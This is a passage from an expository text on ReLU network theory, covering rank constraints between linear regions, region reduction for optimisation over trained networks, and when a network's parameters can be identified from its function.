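When an input moves from the region where only the first neuron is on to the region where both are on, the map changes by $M_{01}$, which has rank 1. With one hidden layer, switching on a neuron always adds the product of its column of outgoing weights and its row of incoming weights.

Continuity alone forces the change between neighbouring regions to have rank 1, because two linear functions that agree along a hyperplane can differ only in how they respond to movement away from it. *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks* (2026) expresses this as a rule for networks of any depth, in which the linear function on a region equals that of any neighbour plus or minus a single ReLU term. A region with four neighbours therefore has four such expressions for the same function.

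With one hidden layer, the change is also the same all along a neuron's boundary. Where two boundaries cross, the maps on the four surrounding regions therefore satisfy

$$M_{11}+M_{00}=M_{10}+M_{01},$$

so any three of them determine the fourth. This holds for networks with a single output too. In the example with 96 neurons, the boundaries cross at 4,560 points, and there is one such equation at each. In a deeper network, the change also depends on which neurons in the other layers are on, so it can differ from one stretch of a boundary to the next.

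### Rank limits for several regions

Alexandr and Montúfar prove further constraints for networks with one hidden layer and no biases. Let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be the maps on any two regions, neighbouring or not.

- The rank of each map is at most the number of neurons that are on in its region.
- The rank of $M_1-M_2$ is at most the number of neurons that are on in exactly one of the regions, because the others cancel.
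- If we place the two matrices side by side or stack them, the rank of the combined matrix is at most the number of neurons that are on in at least one of the regions.

Suppose a network has four inputs, four hidden neurons and four outputs, with neurons 1 to 3 on in one region and neurons 2 to 4 on in the other. Then $M_1$ and $M_2$ each have rank at most 3, and their difference has rank at most 2. The two matrices have 32 entries in total, but the pairs that the network can produce form a 26-dimensional set. A computer calculation confirmed that no other polynomial equations restrict this pair. Alexandr and Montúfar conjecture that the three kinds of limits are the only ones for any two regions.

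Counting parameters can overestimate how freely the two maps can vary. If the same network has only three inputs and three outputs, it has 24 weights. Six dimensions of weight changes have no effect on the two maps, which leaves 18, the number of entries in two $3\times3$ matrices. The network still cannot produce most pairs of matrices, because $M_1-M_2$ has rank at most 2 and its determinant must therefore be zero. The pairs it can produce form a set of only 17 dimensions.

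For more regions, we can multiply each map by an integer and add the results. Each neuron's total is the sum of the integers for the regions where it is on. The rank of the combined map is at most the number of neurons whose total isn't zero. At a crossing, the integers $1,1,-1,-1$ give every neuron a total of zero, which yields the equation above. There are infinitely many such combinations. Finitely many of the resulting equations must imply all the others, but nobody has a general rule for choosing them.

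Similar limits hold for deeper networks if we count paths instead of neurons, but they can be loose. In one example, two regions differ in the state of a single first-layer neuron. Six paths run through that neuron, so the path count bounds the rank of the difference between the two regions' maps by 6. The actual rank is 1, because all six paths begin with the same incoming weights.

These results concern equations only. The weights must also produce the assumed activation patterns on the data, which adds inequalities that Alexandr and Montúfar leave for future work.

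### Many regions with similar functions

The rank limits allow neighbouring regions to have very different linear functions, but in practice the difference may be small. A neuron with tiny outgoing weights creates as many regions as any other neuron, although the output hardly changes when it switches on.

Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, investigated whether the number of regions is a good measure of how nonlinear a trained image classifier is. They found the regions along straight paths through input space and measured the area between the network's output along each path and the straight line joining its values at the two ends.

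In one experiment, ResNet-18 networks of increasing width were trained on CIFAR-10 images with 20% noisy labels. The number of regions along the paths grew steadily with width. The area grew with width while the networks were overfitting, then shrank along with the test error as width increased further. Among the widest networks, increasing the width therefore added regions while bringing the outputs closer to a straight line.

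Gamba and colleagues also report that the functions on neighbouring regions became more similar. A small area doesn't prove this by itself, since a sawtooth with tiny teeth stays close to a straight line while its slope keeps changing sign. They conclude that region counts can overstate the complexity of large networks.

### Removing regions to search for the best input

Unnecessary regions can slow the search for the input with the best output. Chemical engineers, for example, train networks to replace slow simulations of a process, then search for the operating conditions with the best predicted result. An exact solver uses a binary variable for each hidden neuron to record whether it is on. Each consistent set of values for these variables corresponds to an input region.

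This search for an input depends on the input partition, whereas training depends on the parameter partition. For a network with 125 hidden neurons, the search involves 125 on-or-off states, while training on 1,000 data points involves 125,000, one for each neuron and data point. Removing input regions after training therefore makes only the search easier.

Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, simplify a trained network in three steps, based on a large sample of inputs:

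1. If a neuron is on for at most 10% of the sample, they lower its bias until it is always off, then delete it.
2. If two neurons in a layer have nearly proportional outputs, they merge them.
3. If a neuron is on for at least 90% of the sample, they raise its bias until it is always on, so the solver no longer has to consider its state.

The method skips neurons that would need too large a shift and adjusts the next layer's biases to compensate for the average error. In a small random network, these steps reduced the number of regions from 107 to 44.

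They then tested the method on networks with five layers of 25 neurons, trained to reproduce a standard hilly function of two variables. Some of the networks were regularised with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. The last column gives the solving time when the solver also received tighter bounds on each neuron's pre-activation. All figures are averages over five networks.

| Network | Regions | Solving time | With tighter bounds |
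|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6,717 | 147 s | 49 s |
| Region-reduced | 5,670 | 49 s | 20 s |
| Regularised original | 8,560 | 10 s | 3.3 s |
| Regularised, region-reduced | 7,045 | 10 s | 1.6 s |

Region reduction made the search about three times faster for the unregularised networks, but tighter bounds alone gave the same speedup. The regularised networks had more regions than the others and still took far less time to search, so the number of regions can't be the main factor. Region reduction also removes neurons, which may account for part of its benefit. It also made the unregularised networks less accurate, raising their average error from 0.023 to 0.101.

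Region reduction helped most with the hardest searches. In a model of biomass gasification with eight hidden layers, the solver failed to finish within two hours for any of the five unregularised networks. After region reduction, it solved all five in less than three minutes on average. In a larger problem on aviation fuel production, which involved three networks, region reduction cut the solving time of regularised networks by 40–50%. But it left two cases without a solution, probably because small prediction errors made one of the constraints impossible to satisfy.

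### Changes of parameters that leave the function the same

We can recover a ReLU network's parameters from its function at best up to two symmetries, permutation and rescaling. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their weights and biases, doesn't change the function. Neither does multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. For example, $3\,[2x+2]_+$ and $[6x+6]_+$ are the same function.

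Rescaling and permuting neurons don't move any boundary in input space. In parameter space, rescaling keeps $\theta$ in the same region because it doesn't switch any neuron on or off, but permutation usually moves $\theta$ to a different region because the joint activation pattern lists the neurons in order.

A parameter setting is identifiable if every other setting with the same function differs from it only by permutation and rescaling of neurons. To prove that a setting is identifiable, we need to reconstruct it from the function alone, up to these two symmetries.

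### How bends reveal the layers and their weights

The function changes slope at the boundaries between regions, so we can usually locate them. A first-layer boundary determines its neuron's weights and bias up to a common factor. A positive factor makes no difference because of the rescaling symmetry, but a negative factor would swap the sides on which the neuron is on and off.

For deeper neurons, the bends in the boundaries provide the missing information. Consider again the network with two inputs whose second-layer neuron has pre-activation

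$$1-\max(0,x_1)-\max(0,x_2).$$

The two axes are the boundaries of the first-layer neurons. They cross at the origin without bending, as boundaries from the same layer do. The third boundary bends at $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, where it meets the axes. For almost all parameters, a boundary bends only where it meets one from an earlier layer, so the third neuron must belong to a later layer than the other two.

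We can also find the weights from the angles of the bends. The gradient of the pre-activation is $(0,-1)$ to the left of $(0,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ to the right. The difference, $(-1,0)$, is the first neuron's gradient, $(1,0)$, multiplied by the weight between the two neurons, $-1$. The boundary shows only the direction of each gradient, so we can find this weight only up to a factor. But the bend at $(1,0)$ gives the other weight up to the same factor, so we can determine that the two weights are equal.

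Part of the input partition in this example cannot be detected from the output, because the output is zero on both sides of the vertical axis above $(0,1)$. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), by Rolnick and Kording, avoids this difficulty by assuming that the function changes at every boundary.

*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) states the resulting theorem precisely. The theorem requires that, on some part of input space, every boundary is visible and the boundaries of any two neurons in adjacent layers cross. For typical parameter settings that meet these conditions, the function determines the boundaries of all hidden neurons. Apart from the symmetries, it leaves undetermined only the side of its boundary on which each neuron in the last hidden layer is active.

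This uncertainty can be real. For example,

$$[x_1]_++[x_2]_++[-x_1-x_2]_+=[-x_1]_++[-x_2]_++[x_1+x_2]_+,$$

because the two sides differ by $x_1+x_2-(x_1+x_2)=0$. The two networks have the same three boundaries and the same function, but each neuron is on where its counterpart is off. This works only because the three weight vectors add up to zero. Grillo and Montúfar prove that for typical weights no such cancellation occurs, so the function also determines the sides.

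### Functional dimension

The functional dimension at a given $\theta$ is the number of independent directions in parameter space that change the function. It equals the largest rank that the Jacobian of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters can have on any finite dataset. Rescaling gives each hidden neuron one direction along which the function doesn't change, so the functional dimension is at most the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. Permuting neurons doesn't reduce it further because permutations are discrete.

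A formula by Alexandr and Montúfar shows how the regions use up the other freedom in the weights. It covers networks with one hidden layer that is no wider than the input or the output, and no biases. Choose some activation patterns and sort the neurons into groups that have the same state in all of them. If the groups have sizes $g_1,g_2,\dots$, the maps for these patterns together have

$$n_1(n_0+n_2)-(g_1^2+g_2^2+\cdots)$$

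dimensions, where $n_0$, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of inputs, hidden neurons and outputs. The squares appear because we can mix the neurons within a group by any invertible matrix without affecting these maps.

With four neurons in each layer, a single pattern in which all neurons are on gives $32-16=16$ dimensions, the number of entries in a $4\times4$ matrix. The two patterns in the earlier example split the neurons into groups of one, two and one, which gives $32-6=26$. Patterns that distinguish every neuron from every other give $32-4=28$, the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons, because only the rescaling of each hidden neuron is left undetermined.

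According to Alexandr and Montúfar, a 2022 paper by Grigsby, Lindsey, Meyerhoff and Wu studied how symmetries make the functional dimension vary across parameter space. For example, a network with two inputs, three hidden layers of 32 neurons each and one output has 2,241 parameters. If a neuron in the second hidden layer has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, it never turns on, because the outputs it receives are never negative. Its 33 incoming and 32 outgoing parameters then have no effect. The functional dimension is at most 2,081 at such parameter values, compared with a maximum of 2,145 elsewhere.

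### Which networks have identifiable parameters

Grillo and Montúfar's main theorem is that, for every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer, some open set of parameters is identifiable. This set has positive volume, since an open set contains a small ball around each of its points. Earlier results applied only to architectures whose layers never widen towards the output, or whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input.

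These architectures therefore reach the largest functional dimension that rescaling allows. With two inputs and one output, that dimension is 289 for one hidden layer of 96 neurons and 2,145 for three hidden layers of 32, although the two architectures typically have about the same number of input regions.

The proof constructs a suitable network layer by layer. Within a bounded part of its input, each layer has nearly parallel boundaries that don't cross each other, and the boundaries of the next layer cross all of them. At every point of that part, at least one of the layer's neurons is active, though not always the same one, which keeps the earlier boundaries visible in the output. These properties persist under small changes to the weights, so they hold on an open set. Grillo and Montúfar then remove the exceptional settings whose functions can also come from atypical parameters.

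The bends also limit how shallow an equivalent network can be. If one boundary bends at a second, and the second bends at a third, the three boundaries must come from neurons in three different layers of any typical network that computes the function. Grillo and Montúfar use this to show that most architectures have an open set of parameters for which no shallower network with typical parameters, however wide, can compute the same function.

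"Most" in the paper's title refers to architectures, not to parameter settings. The theorem doesn't establish how large the identifiable set is or how often training ends in it. The always-off neuron shows that an architecture can also have an open set of unidentifiable parameters.

In that example, one could simply delete the neuron. But Grillo and Montúfar also construct open sets of parameters that aren't identifiable even though no network with fewer neurons in the same layers computes the same function. A network with one input and one neuron in each of two hidden layers is too narrow for their theorem, but it shows how this can happen. For every $b>-1$,

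$$\big[[x+b]_+-1-b\big]_+=[x-1]_+.$$

Both neurons are necessary, since removing either would leave a constant function, but the function doesn't determine $b$. The first neuron's boundary is at $x=-b$, so it moves as $b$ changes, but it always stays below 1. The second neuron is off for inputs below 1, so the boundary never produces a kink in the output.
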